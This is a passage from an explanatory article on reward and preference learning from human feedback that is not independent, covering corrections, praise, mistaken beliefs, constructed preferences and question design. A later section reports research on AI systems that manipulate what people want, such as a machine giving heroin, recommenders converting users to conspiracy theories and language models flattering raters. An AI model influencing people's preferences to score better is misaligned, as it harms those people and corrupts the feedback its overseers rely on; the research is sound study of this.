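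Later papers assume a more specific learning rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) assumes that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that increases expected reward. An observer sees the learner's successive policies and looks for a reward that explains each update. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the observer sees only the learner's actions, but the updates are assumed to be small and of known size. An engineer may know the update size for a software agent, but there is no way to look it up for a person.

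*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still finding out what they like. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. The person sees the payoff after each choice, while the robot sees only what the person chose. The person is learning only about the rewards, whereas Giles and Chan's learner may also not know where its actions lead.

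People who do better alone don't necessarily do better with the robot's help. Suppose someone repeats an option after a win and switches after a loss. This is a poor strategy for a person alone, because it ignores everything before the latest payoff. But each choice reveals to the robot whether the previous one paid off, so the robot can keep the long record of payoffs that the person doesn't. A robot that assumed the choices were conditionally independent would lose this information, because it comes from the dependence between successive choices.

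Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer about a learner's preferences without knowing its learning rule. They consider no-regret learners, which in the long run do as well on average as if they had followed the best fixed policy from the start, and learners that gradually approach noisily rational choice. For each kind, they either prove guarantees for particular inference methods or show that such guarantees are impossible.

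The no-regret condition restricts only the learner's average performance, so it doesn't determine how to interpret any single action. A person can satisfy it while occasionally making bizarre choices, as long as these become rare. It is therefore safer to assume than a particular learning rule, but it lets the observer infer less from each demonstration.

### Corrections that make sense only together

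A person may also make a correction in stages because they can't change everything at once. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong container. A person can push only one arm at a time to redirect them. Pushing the first arm squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that considers the first push alone will conclude that the person doesn't mind the bag losing its shape.

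A simplified version shows the size of the error. Suppose that pushing either arm is enough to get the bag to the right container, which adds 2 to the person's reward. A distorted bag subtracts 3 for a careful person and nothing for a careless one, and the effort of each push subtracts 0.5. The person decides whether to push the left arm, then whether to push the right one. The robot assigns equal probability to the two kinds of person.

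For a careful person, the left push taken alone has a net reward of 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5, so with β = 1 they would make it 18% of the time, compared with 82% for a careless person. After the left push, a careful person pushes the right arm 92% of the time to restore the bag. A careless person does so 38% of the time, because for them the second push is wasted effort. Multiplying the probabilities of the two pushes gives 0.17 for the careful person and 0.31 for the careless one. The robot therefore assigns a 65% probability to the person being careless, even though it saw them restore the bag.

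### The likelihood of a sequence

Li and colleagues instead give a score to the whole sequence of corrections:

D = Σₜ αᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ, θ) − γ Σₜ ‖aₜ‖²

Here K is the number of corrections, aₜ is the force of correction t, and ξₜ is the path the robot would follow after that correction. Each correction changes more than one point because the robot spreads its effect smoothly along the rest of the path.

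R(ξₜ, θ) is the reward of that path for a person with weights θ. The sum includes the intermediate paths because people usually avoid crushing the groceries even briefly. Earlier paths count less, with the last path's reward multiplied by 1, the one before it by α, the one before that by α², and so on. The final term subtracts γ times the total effort of the pushes, which lowers the probability of any candidate θ under which some of the pushes were pointless.

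The probability of the sequence is proportional to exp(D). In the simplified example, set α = 0.5 and treat leaving an arm alone as a push of zero force:

| Event | Careful person | Careless person |
|---|---|---|
| Left push, considered alone | 18% | 82% |
| Left push, considered as part of the sequence | 59% | 78% |
| Right push after a left push, in both models | 92% | 38% |
| Both pushes, as separate corrections | 17% | 31% |
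| Both pushes, as a sequence | 55% | 29% |

The posterior probability that the person is careful rises from 35% to 65%. Only the interpretation of the left push changes, because a careful person is willing to make it if they intend to push the right arm next. The right push has the same probability in both models given the arms' positions.

A product of separate factors could therefore give the same answer in this example, if the first factor accounted for where the push could lead. Ramachandran and Amir's expert already looks ahead in this way. The independent method that Li and colleagues use for comparison scores each correction by the path it immediately produces. Its errors in their experiments may come from not looking ahead as much as from the independence assumption.

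The probabilities for all possible sequences must add up to one, but adding up exp(D) over every combination of pushes would take too long. Li and colleagues divide by its largest possible value instead, which gives

P(sequence | θ) ≈ exp(D − D*)

where D* is the best score that K corrections could achieve for a person with weights θ. The robot estimates D* for each candidate in advance, by trying random times for the pushes and optimising their force, so that it can update the posterior while the person is still correcting it. In the simplified example the shortcut gives 62% for the careful person instead of 65%.

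### Results from people who correct robots

Nine people each took part in five episodes of the grocery bag experiment. The robot had to identify the person's reward from three candidates, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct episodes out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of corrections | 82% | 37 |
| Each correction independently | 31% | 14 |
| Final path only | 53% | 24 |

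The independent method did no better than guessing. Sometimes it gave the true reward a high probability at first, then a lower one as more corrections arrived. The method that uses only the final path has to wait until the end of the task, so it can't help with the task in progress.

In another experiment, 15 people corrected simulated robots in a web browser. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence of corrections, because people could fix nearly everything. With two robots that had to keep their formation, the final path was much less informative. Dependence between corrections seems to matter most when people can't fully fix the robot's behaviour.

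The experiment's setup favours the sequence method. The researchers told participants which reward to pursue, showed them a path that achieved it, and asked them to make the robot behave as well as possible with as little effort as possible, which are the two parts of D. People at home with their own preferences may stop correcting a robot once it is good enough, or change their minds halfway through. The experiment shows that the method works for people who follow the model's assumptions, but nine participants are too few to show how much accuracy varies from person to person.

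Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, ran another comparison. Their score for a series of corrections adds up the rewards of the corrected paths and subtracts the squared distance between each path and the previous one, so each correction builds on the last. They also replace the shortcut that uses D*, which is accurate only for people who choose very reliably. Instead, for each set of weights θ it considers, their program generates corrections that a person with those weights might have made and uses them to cancel the quantity that is too hard to compute.

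Ten people physically corrected a robot arm in three tasks, after watching the motion they were supposed to teach. The program's estimated weights were closer to the assigned ones when it treated the corrections as dependent on one another. Hoegerman and Losey noticed that people often used a correction to fix what had gone wrong in the previous one.

They report this difference as F(1,29) = 10.1 with p < .001, but the two numbers don't match. With these degrees of freedom, p falls below .001 only if F exceeds about 13.4. An F of 10.1 gives p ≈ .0035, which is still well below the usual threshold of .05.

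More seriously, the 29 degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis counted 30 combinations of person and task as independent observations, although only ten people supplied them. Someone who corrects robots in an unusual way will probably do so in all three tasks. If each person's three results were identical, there would be only ten independent observations, F would be about 3.1, and p would be about 0.11. The correct values probably lie between these and the reported ones. The study's statistics thus appear to rely on an independence assumption much like the one its method drops.

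### Praise that depends on the learner's progress

Teachers also react to how the learner has been doing. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain squares. After each step, participants gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50, labeled from a mild electric shock to praise and treats.

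The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds its behaviour was bad (crossing the forbidden squares), alright (avoiding them by a detour) or good (taking the shortest permitted route). In the third round every dog took the detour, so all participants rated the same first step.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback for the same step | Median |
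|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. The first group differed significantly from each of the other two, in the statistical sense, but those two did not differ significantly from each other. All participants had the same instructions about what the dog should do, so a program that treated the feedback as a fixed rating of the step would infer different preferences from people with the same goal.

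MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function, the value of an action minus the value of what the learner currently tends to do. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 6 and 10. If a robot has always taken the worst route, switching to the middle one earns +6. If it has always taken the best route, switching to the middle one earns −4. A robot that has fully adopted a route gets no more praise for it, which would explain why trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Fatigue would also explain the decline, but it would not lead one group to praise the same step that another group criticizes.

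However, the advantage function doesn't fit the middle group. The dog behaved as it had before, so the feedback should have been close to zero. It was clearly negative instead, possibly because participants expected the dog to improve after two rounds of training.

Jeon and colleagues use such an expectation in their model of reward and punishment. A person compares the path the robot took with the path they expected, and

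P(reward) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(actual path) − R(expected path)]))

If the person's expectation depends only on the robot's recent behaviour, the program can include that behaviour in the current question, and the likelihood remains a product. This holds even though earlier feedback shaped the behaviour, just as it holds in active querying, where earlier answers determine the next question. But expectations also depend on how fast a person thinks the robot should learn, which the program cannot observe. A demanding trainer will rate harshly throughout the session, and this hidden standard makes the ratings dependent even when θ is known.

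Misreading this kind of feedback can undo what a robot has learned. TAMER, an earlier method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, treats each piece of feedback as an example of a fixed reward for the action. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. They taught it to stay still by giving many rapid rewards that added up to a large one. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. But after a single reward for this, it moved forward, because the smaller reward lowered the program's estimate of the value of staying still.

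Their own method, COACH, avoids this by using feedback to adjust the robot's behaviour directly, so that any reward makes an action more likely. It learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes, while TAMER failed on the two that required combining simpler behaviours. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to use the method. COACH doesn't estimate θ, so it gives no posterior over what the trainer cares about.

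### Choosing one kind of feedback over another

A person's choice between correcting a robot, instructing it and switching it off is also evidence about θ. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and model it as noisily rational, based on the reward the person expects from each kind of feedback.

Suppose a robot is about to drive down a noisy street at night, which is worth −4 to the customer, and switching it off is worth 0. The customer could also redirect the robot to a quiet street, which would be worth 3 to a customer who dislikes only the noise and −3 to one who wants no deliveries at night. If the only options were to switch the robot off or let it continue, either customer would switch it off 98% of the time with β = 1. A program that considers only these two options learns nothing about which customer it has.

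But 5% of the time, the customer who dislikes only the noise would switch the robot off instead of redirecting it, and the other customer would do so 95% of the time. Taking the meta-choice into account gives odds of 20 to 1 that the customer wants no deliveries at night.

This inference assumes that the customer knows about both options and believes that both work. A customer who has tried twice to redirect the robot without success might switch it off even though they would have preferred the quiet street. The meta-choice then depends on earlier corrections and on how the robot responded to them. The program can include those events in the likelihood if it recorded them, but it would still need a model of how quickly people give up.

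### Feedback based on mistaken beliefs

All the feedback in a session may also depend on what the person believes about the task. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this with 211 people, mostly undergraduates at one American university. Participants helped plan a character's route to a cookie past a series of holes. Pictures showed the ground as grass or ice, and a randomly assigned message then described it as stable or dangerously slippery. The goal was the same for everyone.

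Participants gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a planned route, and placing obstacles that stopped the character and made it replan. The researchers scored each kind of feedback by how closely it matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground. The best route depends heavily on whether one believes the ground is slippery. If the penalty is 100 for falling into a hole and 1 for each step, and the character slips towards the hole a third of the time, then the risk of falling adds about 33 to the expected penalty for a step along the edge, which would be only 1 on stable ground.

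People who read that the ground was stable gave feedback closer to the stable-ground routes, by about one standard deviation in total. Their ratings of the risk accounted for 0.59 standard deviations of this shift when the pictures showed grass (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 when the pictures showed ice (0.15 to 0.55). The study found no evidence that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not avoid it.

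The message's effect on feedback is more certain than how much of it came through perceived risk. The researchers randomised the message but not the perceived risk, so a trait such as general caution could explain part of the link between perceived risk and feedback. They controlled for participants' earlier judgments and behaviour, which reduces this problem but doesn't rule it out. The message may also have influenced some people directly by hinting at what kind of route the researchers wanted.

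If a program correctly represents the ground as stable and assumes that the person knows this too, it can explain a long detour only through the reward weights, so it will infer that the person likes long routes or dislikes edges. Shaheen and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ze Gong and Yu Zhang showing that ignoring a person's mistaken beliefs can lead a program to infer the opposite of what the person wants. They also cite a 2025 study by Sylee Dandekar and others, in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities influenced which of its behaviours they chose.

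Because the same belief affects every answer, more answers from the same person will not correct the error. If the belief changes during the session, the answers will change even though the weights don't. Shaheen and colleagues prevented this by never showing the character move, so their experiment couldn't measure how quickly people revise a mistaken belief. They did find a small order effect when the pictures showed ice, with feedback 0.17 standard deviations closer to the slippery-ground routes in the first game than in the third. Order had no clear effect when the pictures showed grass.

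Watching a robot work would correct some of a person's mistaken beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious person may never let the robot near the edge. The person then never sees that the ground there is safe, and each correction to keep the robot away adds to the program's evidence that the person dislikes edges.

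## Choosing what to estimate when answering changes the preference

A customer who says "fast" early in a session and "quiet" later may have made mistakes at first, found out what they wanted all along, or come to want something new. Any correction for dependence moves the estimate towards some quantity, and these three explanations imply different quantities.

### Three readings of the same answers

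Suppose 30% of the customer's early answers are "quiet" and 80% of the late ones, so the log odds rise from −0.85 to 1.39. With β = 1, one can write

log odds at question t = D + eₜ

where D is the quiet route's advantage in reward under the customer's weights, and eₜ is anything else that affects the answer.

If the early answers were errors, D is 1.39 throughout, and e starts at about −2.2 and fades, as an anchor's effect might. A low β would not explain the early answers, because it moves the share of "quiet" answers toward 50% but never past it. If the customer was discovering their own weights, D is again 1.39 throughout, but e comes from a mistaken belief about how much they would like the quiet route. If the customer formed a new preference, e is zero and D rises from −0.85 to 1.39.

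All three versions give every answer the same probability, so collecting more answers to this question can't distinguish them. The data also don't show that the late answers are better, because someone who attributes them to tiredness can set D to −0.85 and let the error grow.

### The case for each reading

The standard model treats variation in a person's answers as noise around fixed weights, and the best argument for it is its usefulness. Charles Plott, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, admits that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, but says that economists keep it because no other theory does as much. If the weights are fixed, a program can predict choices it has never asked about, and extra answers have the clear purpose of bringing its estimate closer to a number that existed before the first question. The assumption is probably close to true for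 many judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues, who criticise it, accept that people often have stable preferences when one output is clearly better than another. Noise could also explain much of the inconsistency in answers to the kidney questions.

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*, Plott (1996) proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but must first find out what they are. If this is right, later answers should reflect those preferences better, because practice and feedback should have removed the early mistakes.

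*Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2017) reviews experiments that fit this view. People who chose repeatedly between gambles without feedback kept making combinations of choices that violate standard rational choice theory, but they did so less often with feedback. In other experiments, researchers fixed what a good was worth to each participant, and people's choices converged on that value. This is good evidence that people can learn a correct answer, but the researchers had set that answer themselves, so the same method can't check whether someone's bids for wine converge on their true taste.

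Delaney and colleagues also turn the hypothesis into a mathematical model. Their consumer, Alice, has a fixed utility function but only an estimate of its parameters. In each period she buys what looks best according to that estimate, and she corrects her estimate for a good once she has consumed it often enough. Given enough time, she learns her taste for everything she is willing to try. But she never tries a good she expects to dislike, so she never corrects that expectation. Her choices become stable, but they are certain to become the right ones only if everything she rejected at the start really is bad for her, so anyone who relies on last answers can be relying on an uncorrected mistake.

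A customer who is convinced that the quiet route is hopeless could settle on "fast" in the same way. Alice also learns by consuming goods, not by answering questions about them. Twenty hypothetical questions give the customer practice at answering, but they don't show what riding either route is like. The discovered preference hypothesis therefore supports relying on late answers mainly when the robot drives the chosen route between questions.

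Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking to discover. In Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of his argument, people build a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. Some of the best evidence comes from preference reversals, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. People choose one gamble over another, yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. Each answer may be deliberate, but no single ranking produces both, so averaging them would not recover a pre-existing ranking.

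Constructed preferences can still carry information. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on it can be defensible. But the 75% depends on both the person and the set of contexts, so a different set could give a different number.

Starting people with different questions can partly test whether they discover their preferences or construct them. Their answers should converge if they discover fixed tastes, but may stay apart if they construct their preferences, as prices did in the anchoring experiments. However, as Alice's case shows, two people with identical fixed tastes can also settle on different choices if they reject different goods at the start. Lasting differences are therefore evidence that people haven't fully discovered their tastes, but they don't prove that people had no fixed tastes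 to begin with.

### Four targets that disagree

The robot still needs a route, whichever reading is right. Suppose the program is trying to estimate the longest extra delay the customer would accept for the quiet route. Its questions start from a short delay, and the customer says 4 minutes at first and 6 by the end of the session. If the questions had started from a long delay, the same customer would have said 13 minutes at first and 9 by the end. A week later, after learning about this effect and thinking about the neighbours the robot wakes, the customer settles on 10.

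| Target | Delay accepted | Route if quiet takes 5 minutes longer | 7 minutes longer | 9 minutes longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 4 minutes | fast | fast | fast |
| Last answer | 6 minutes | quiet | fast | fast |
| Average over both orders | 8 minutes | quiet | quiet | fast |
| Answer endorsed on reflection | 10 minutes | quiet | quiet | quiet |

A program that treats the first and last answers as noisy reports of a fixed number would estimate 5 minutes. If the session had started from the long delay, the program would have estimated 11 minutes.

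A customer's first answer is unaffected by earlier answers, but it is still influenced by the first question, and the customer has had no practice. The last answer benefits from practice but also reflects every other effect of the session. Averaging over question orders removes the effect of the order the customer happened to get. However, it requires the same customer's answers under other orders, which researchers can't collect because a first session can't be repeated. They can instead randomise the order across people and estimate a group average, though even that average depends on which orders they include.

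An answer that a person endorses on reflection is backed by their own considered judgment, which is a strong reason to prefer it when the stakes are high. But reflection is another round of questioning, and its result may depend on what the person learns and who explains it. Reflection also takes time, so people could do it for only a few questions.

The choice of target doesn't always change the recommendation. If the quiet route takes three minutes longer, it is the recommended route under all four targets. It is worth checking whether the choice matters before arguing about which target is correct.

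### Armstrong's argument about preferences and biases

In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) argues that a learner is led to confuse preferences with biases by assuming that the person has a fixed reward and knows what it is. One might make this assumption in the hope of avoiding the choice of what to estimate. Armstrong criticises cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work together to maximise a reward that only the person knows.

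Behaviour is evidence about preferences only under assumptions about how the two are connected. A diner who keeps ordering the same hot pot probably likes it, but may not if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. Armstrong considers a person who would refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but would say "yes" after someone had given it to them. If both answers express the person's true reward, heroin must be bad for them before the first dose and good afterwards. A machine that maximises this reward might force the first dose on them.

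Banning rewards that depend on circumstances would not solve the problem, because people reasonably want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. Their tastes can also change harmlessly. Someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and Armstrong doesn't object to a machine mildly encouraging this. To treat heroin differently, the machine needs a judgment about which changes are legitimate, and the person's answers don't include one.

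We can test the argument with two models. In the conditional model, a dose has a reward of −2 before the person's first dose and +2 afterwards. In the craving model, the reward is always −2, but craving adds 4 to the log odds of "yes" after the first dose. With β = 1, both models predict "no" 88% of the time beforehand and "yes" 88% of the time afterwards, so collecting more of these answers never changes the relative odds of the two models. Both use two numbers, so preferring the simpler model doesn't help us choose between them either.

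Yet the models imply opposite actions. Over ten days with one dose a day, the total reward is −2 + 9 × 2 = 16 in the conditional model and −20 in the craving model. A program that allows for neither a conditional reward nor craving, and has as many answers from before the first dose as from after it, would estimate a reward of zero. That estimate implies that the person doesn't care, which is false in both models.

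The argument therefore holds in this case, but the main fault is assuming that people report their reward accurately. The craving model also has a fixed reward, and it avoids the mistake because it accounts for how craving distorts the answers. Evidence of that distortion has to come from elsewhere, such as what people say about their addiction years later, and trusting those statements is another assumption about how behaviour relates to preferences.

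Rohin Shah, whose comments prompted the post, replied that he had been making a narrower point about whether a machine would manipulate its own learning process. He agreed that inferring rewards by assuming people are rational would be strange and probably unsafe. Charlie Steiner had suggested that a cooperative person would tell the machine what they want. Armstrong accepts that such warnings make the method slightly safer. But a very capable machine could predict when the person would give a warning and when they would retract it, and would still have to decide which statement to believe.

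Ordinary questions raise the same issue. A customer who keeps saying "fast" after a hasty first answer may be biased, or may really care about being consistent.

### When the system can change the answer

A machine that can influence preferences may do worse than misread them. In the discussion below *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, another of Armstrong's posts, a reader describes a machine that can either give a person heroin or ask first. The reward it infers depends on what it does:

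| Action taken | Inferred reward for giving heroin | Inferred reward for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Give heroin | 5 | 7 |
| Ask first | −1 | 1 |

Asking is better under both inferred rewards. But the machine scores each action by the reward it will infer after taking that action. It therefore expects 5 from giving heroin and 1 from asking, so it gives heroin.

Choosing a question can have the same effect. If a program's designers judge it by how satisfied customers say they are, it can improve its score by starting with the question that produces the preferences easiest to satisfy. A program that asks a fixed list of questions and only reports the answers gains nothing from changing them.

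Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study such influence in general. In their model, each action can change both the outside world and the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. If no way of acting is best under all of them, the designers must decide which ones count. The paper compares eight possible objectives:

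| Objective | Preferences that count | Behaviour it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Any influence that the person approves of afterwards |
| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Keeping old preferences in place, or acting on them after the person has dropped them |
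| Natural shifts | Those the person would have developed without the system | Influence that those preferences favour |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | Doing little or nothing |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designers consider correct | Whatever that set favours, even if it leads the person to abandon it |
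| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often, doing nothing |

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want to. Showing them to him scores −100 under his original preferences and +100 under his new ones. The real-time total is zero after two steps and 100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead converts him. Under the final objective, planning one step ahead is enough. Under the initial objective, the system won't convert Bob if he starts out uninterested, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will convert him back whenever he loses interest.

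The initial objective can also reward a system for changing someone's preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him one, even though he gets a reward of −10 per step under his new preferences.

A person's first answers correspond roughly to the initial objective, their last answers to the final objective, and the answers they endorse on reflection to a privileged set. Natural shifts would be useful for a questionnaire to estimate because they exclude the effect of being questioned, but people who never answer a question provide no answers from which to estimate them.

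Carroll and colleagues liken training recommender systems on clicks to optimizing the real-time objective. They liken the usual training of language models on human choices to optimizing the final objective, because raters judge an output after reading it and the model can gain by flattering them. Shortening the planning horizon doesn't reliably help. A system that plans only one step ahead would leave Bob alone under the real-time objective, but it would choose clickbait because the loss of trust comes later.

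These small examples show that each objective can fail, but they don't measure how often it does in practice. The analysis also assumes that designers know the possible reward functions and how they change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because choosing between objectives remains difficult even with that knowledge.

### Removing people who answer inconsistently

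Some answers may not express a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but has to answer. A constructed preference depends on which considerations came to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread output or a confusing scale. A genuine preference reflects the person's values, though it may not be fully settled. They recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where people construct preferences, repairing tasks that produce artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

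The researchers classified 44 of the unstable ratings they found in the PRISM data, counting 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person's score for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model was 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive.

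All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, counted as non-attitudes. This is unsurprising because the researchers classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They acknowledge that they could not observe what the raters were thinking.

The other data set comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar requests. Across three pairs that they considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. However, the average ratings for these two requests were 79.6 and 64.7, so raters as a group may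 have seen a difference that the researchers did not.

According to the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority harm classification for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Its more detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Every annotator rated every request, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

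To classify each request, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority, with 50 as the threshold for "harmful". Compared with draws from all the annotators, the majority changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the consistent half, and for 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Together these make 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two, in which case removing inconsistent annotators reverses about 11%. PluriHarms is also deliberately weighted towards borderline requests, whose majorities are easier to reverse.

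Whether removal discards noise depends on what counts as inconsistency. The paper's measure is

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings

On a theme such as self-harm or privacy, someone who rates five requests 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100 will probably score low on the measure, and someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 will probably score high. But the requests differ in severity, so the second person may be responding to those differences. In the paper's statistical model, differences between themes account for about 51% of the variance that the annotators' traits leave unexplained, and differences between annotators account for only 11%. The measure therefore seems to depend more on the theme than on the person.

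Random answers also can't easily explain a reversed majority. Suppose 30 people always call a request harmful, 20 never do, and 50 answer by tossing a coin. On average, 55% of the answers are "harmful", and removing the coin-tossers raises this to 60%, so the majority stays the same. If the 50 instead have unsettled views and say "harmful" 35% of the time, the overall share is 47.5%, and removing them reverses the majority. A reversal therefore requires either a sample small enough for chance to matter or a removed group that leans the other way.

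The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm ratings. Careless people may favour the low end of the scale, in which case removing them would help. But people who see more borderline requests as harmless may also vary their ratings more, and removing them would give stricter raters more influence. Demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so they don't help to decide between these explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators would improve a reward model.

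Repeated ratings of the same requests would give a fairer basis for excluding people. Someone who again answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 a month later has stable views and should stay in the data. If a person's ratings of a disputed request keep crossing the middle of the scale, their view may be unsettled. A program can represent that view as a probability near one half without removing the person.

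## Ordering the questions and testing the answers

Dependence is much easier to find in a session designed to reveal it. Unless a question appears twice, nobody can check whether the customer would answer it the same way again. Nobody can separate the effect of tiredness from that of the late questions themselves if everyone gets the same order.

### Planning the session

The table lists the steps in the order in which one would take them.

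| Step | Dependence it reduces or reveals | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Practice questions | Reduce changes caused by learning the task | Time, and a practice question can itself become an anchor |
| Breaks | Reduce tiredness, and reveal it if their timing is random | Time, and some people leave |
| A random order for each person | Keeps an order effect from hitting the same questions for everyone | Some people get an awkward order |
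| Repeated questions at planned distances | Reveal memory and states that come and go | Fewer different questions |
| More than one session | Reduces and reveals states that last a whole session | Delay, dropouts, and weights that may change in between |
| A record of position, time taken and everything shown before | Lets the model include influences that would otherwise stay hidden | Storage and privacy |

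Practice questions should cover the range of outcomes, so that the customer knows what counts as a long delay before giving an answer that matters. Their order should vary from person to person, or everyone will start from the same anchor. Concrete cases can show people exceptions to their own rules. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) describe a participant who wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, but later accepted one ending in .edu.

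Randomizing when customers take a break also tests for tiredness. Suppose a random half of the customers rest after question 8 and the others after question 14. Only the first group has rested before questions 9 to 14, so if its answers to those questions are less noisy than the second group's, tiredness probably explains the difference.

Customers who recognise a repeated question may just repeat their earlier answer. Swapping the left and right options makes this less likely and exposes a habit of choosing one side. Five repeats take up a quarter of a 20-question session, though the answers still count as evidence about θ. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full checks are expensive for large data sets, but argue that even a small set of repeated items is useful. They had to choose their two data sets carefully, because in the more widely used ones the same person rarely rates the same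 output twice.

A customer who is tired throughout a session gives answers that look just like those of a customer with smaller weights, and we need another session to tell the two apart. Spreading the same number of answers over more sessions also makes them more informative. If all answers within a session have a correlation of 0.1, then 20 answers in one session carry as much information as 6.9 independent ones. Four sessions of five answers carry as much as 14.3, provided the customer's state on one day is unrelated to their state on the next.

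The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues followed a plan of this kind. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared in every session. Keswani and colleagues report that many participants' estimated weights varied considerably between sessions, which they interpret as a change in the underlying preferences. But estimates from 60 answers would vary even if preferences stayed the same. For someone with a constant 70% chance of saying "quiet", the log odds estimated from two such sessions would typically differ by about 0.4, and weights for several features are harder to estimate than a single log odds.

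Response times are easy to record, but they need careful interpretation. A very fast answer may be careless, while a slow one may mean that the customer likes the options about equally or was interrupted.

### How far random order helps

Asking the questions in a different random order for each person spreads the effect of tiredness across all of them, so no feature looks unimportant merely because its questions came late.

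One person's answers are still not independent. A customer who tires stays tired for several questions in a row, and an anchor from the first question still affects all the others. A program that multiplies the likelihoods of the answers will be as overconfident as before, even if its average estimate over many customers is now close to the truth.

The balance also holds only on average across people. If one customer gets ten questions about windows and ten about minutes in random order, there is an 18% chance that seven or more of the window questions fall in the same half of the session. Shuffling the questions within blocks of four, with two of each kind per block, prevents this.

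Rotating a fixed list so that each customer starts at a different point puts every question in every position equally often. But question 5 still follows question 4 for nearly everyone, so rotation balances the effect of tiredness across questions but not the influence of the previous question.

### Questions chosen from earlier answers

Active querying removes this protection. The rule for choosing questions cancels out of the posterior, as explained at the start, but a mistaken or biased answer still determines which question comes next.

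Suppose a customer would accept a delay of up to 10 minutes for the quiet route. The program searches between 0 and 16 minutes by halving the range, so it asks about 8 minutes first, and the customer hastily says "no". It then asks about 4, 6 and 7 minutes, gets a correct "yes" each time, and concludes that the limit is between 7 and 8. None of the later questions could have exposed the error. If the program had used a fixed list that included 9 minutes, a correct "yes" to that question would have contradicted the first answer.

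A Bayesian program that allows for mistakes would eventually ask about 8 minutes again. If the customer remembers refusing and refuses again to be consistent, the program will count the second refusal as independent confirmation.

Active querying also ties a question's content to its position. Early questions tend to separate very different weights, while later ones often compare options that the program expects the customer to like about equally. If late answers are close to 50–50, the customer may be tired, or the choices may simply be hard. In noisily rational choice, an answer gives information about β in proportion to

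(reward difference)² × P × (1 − P)

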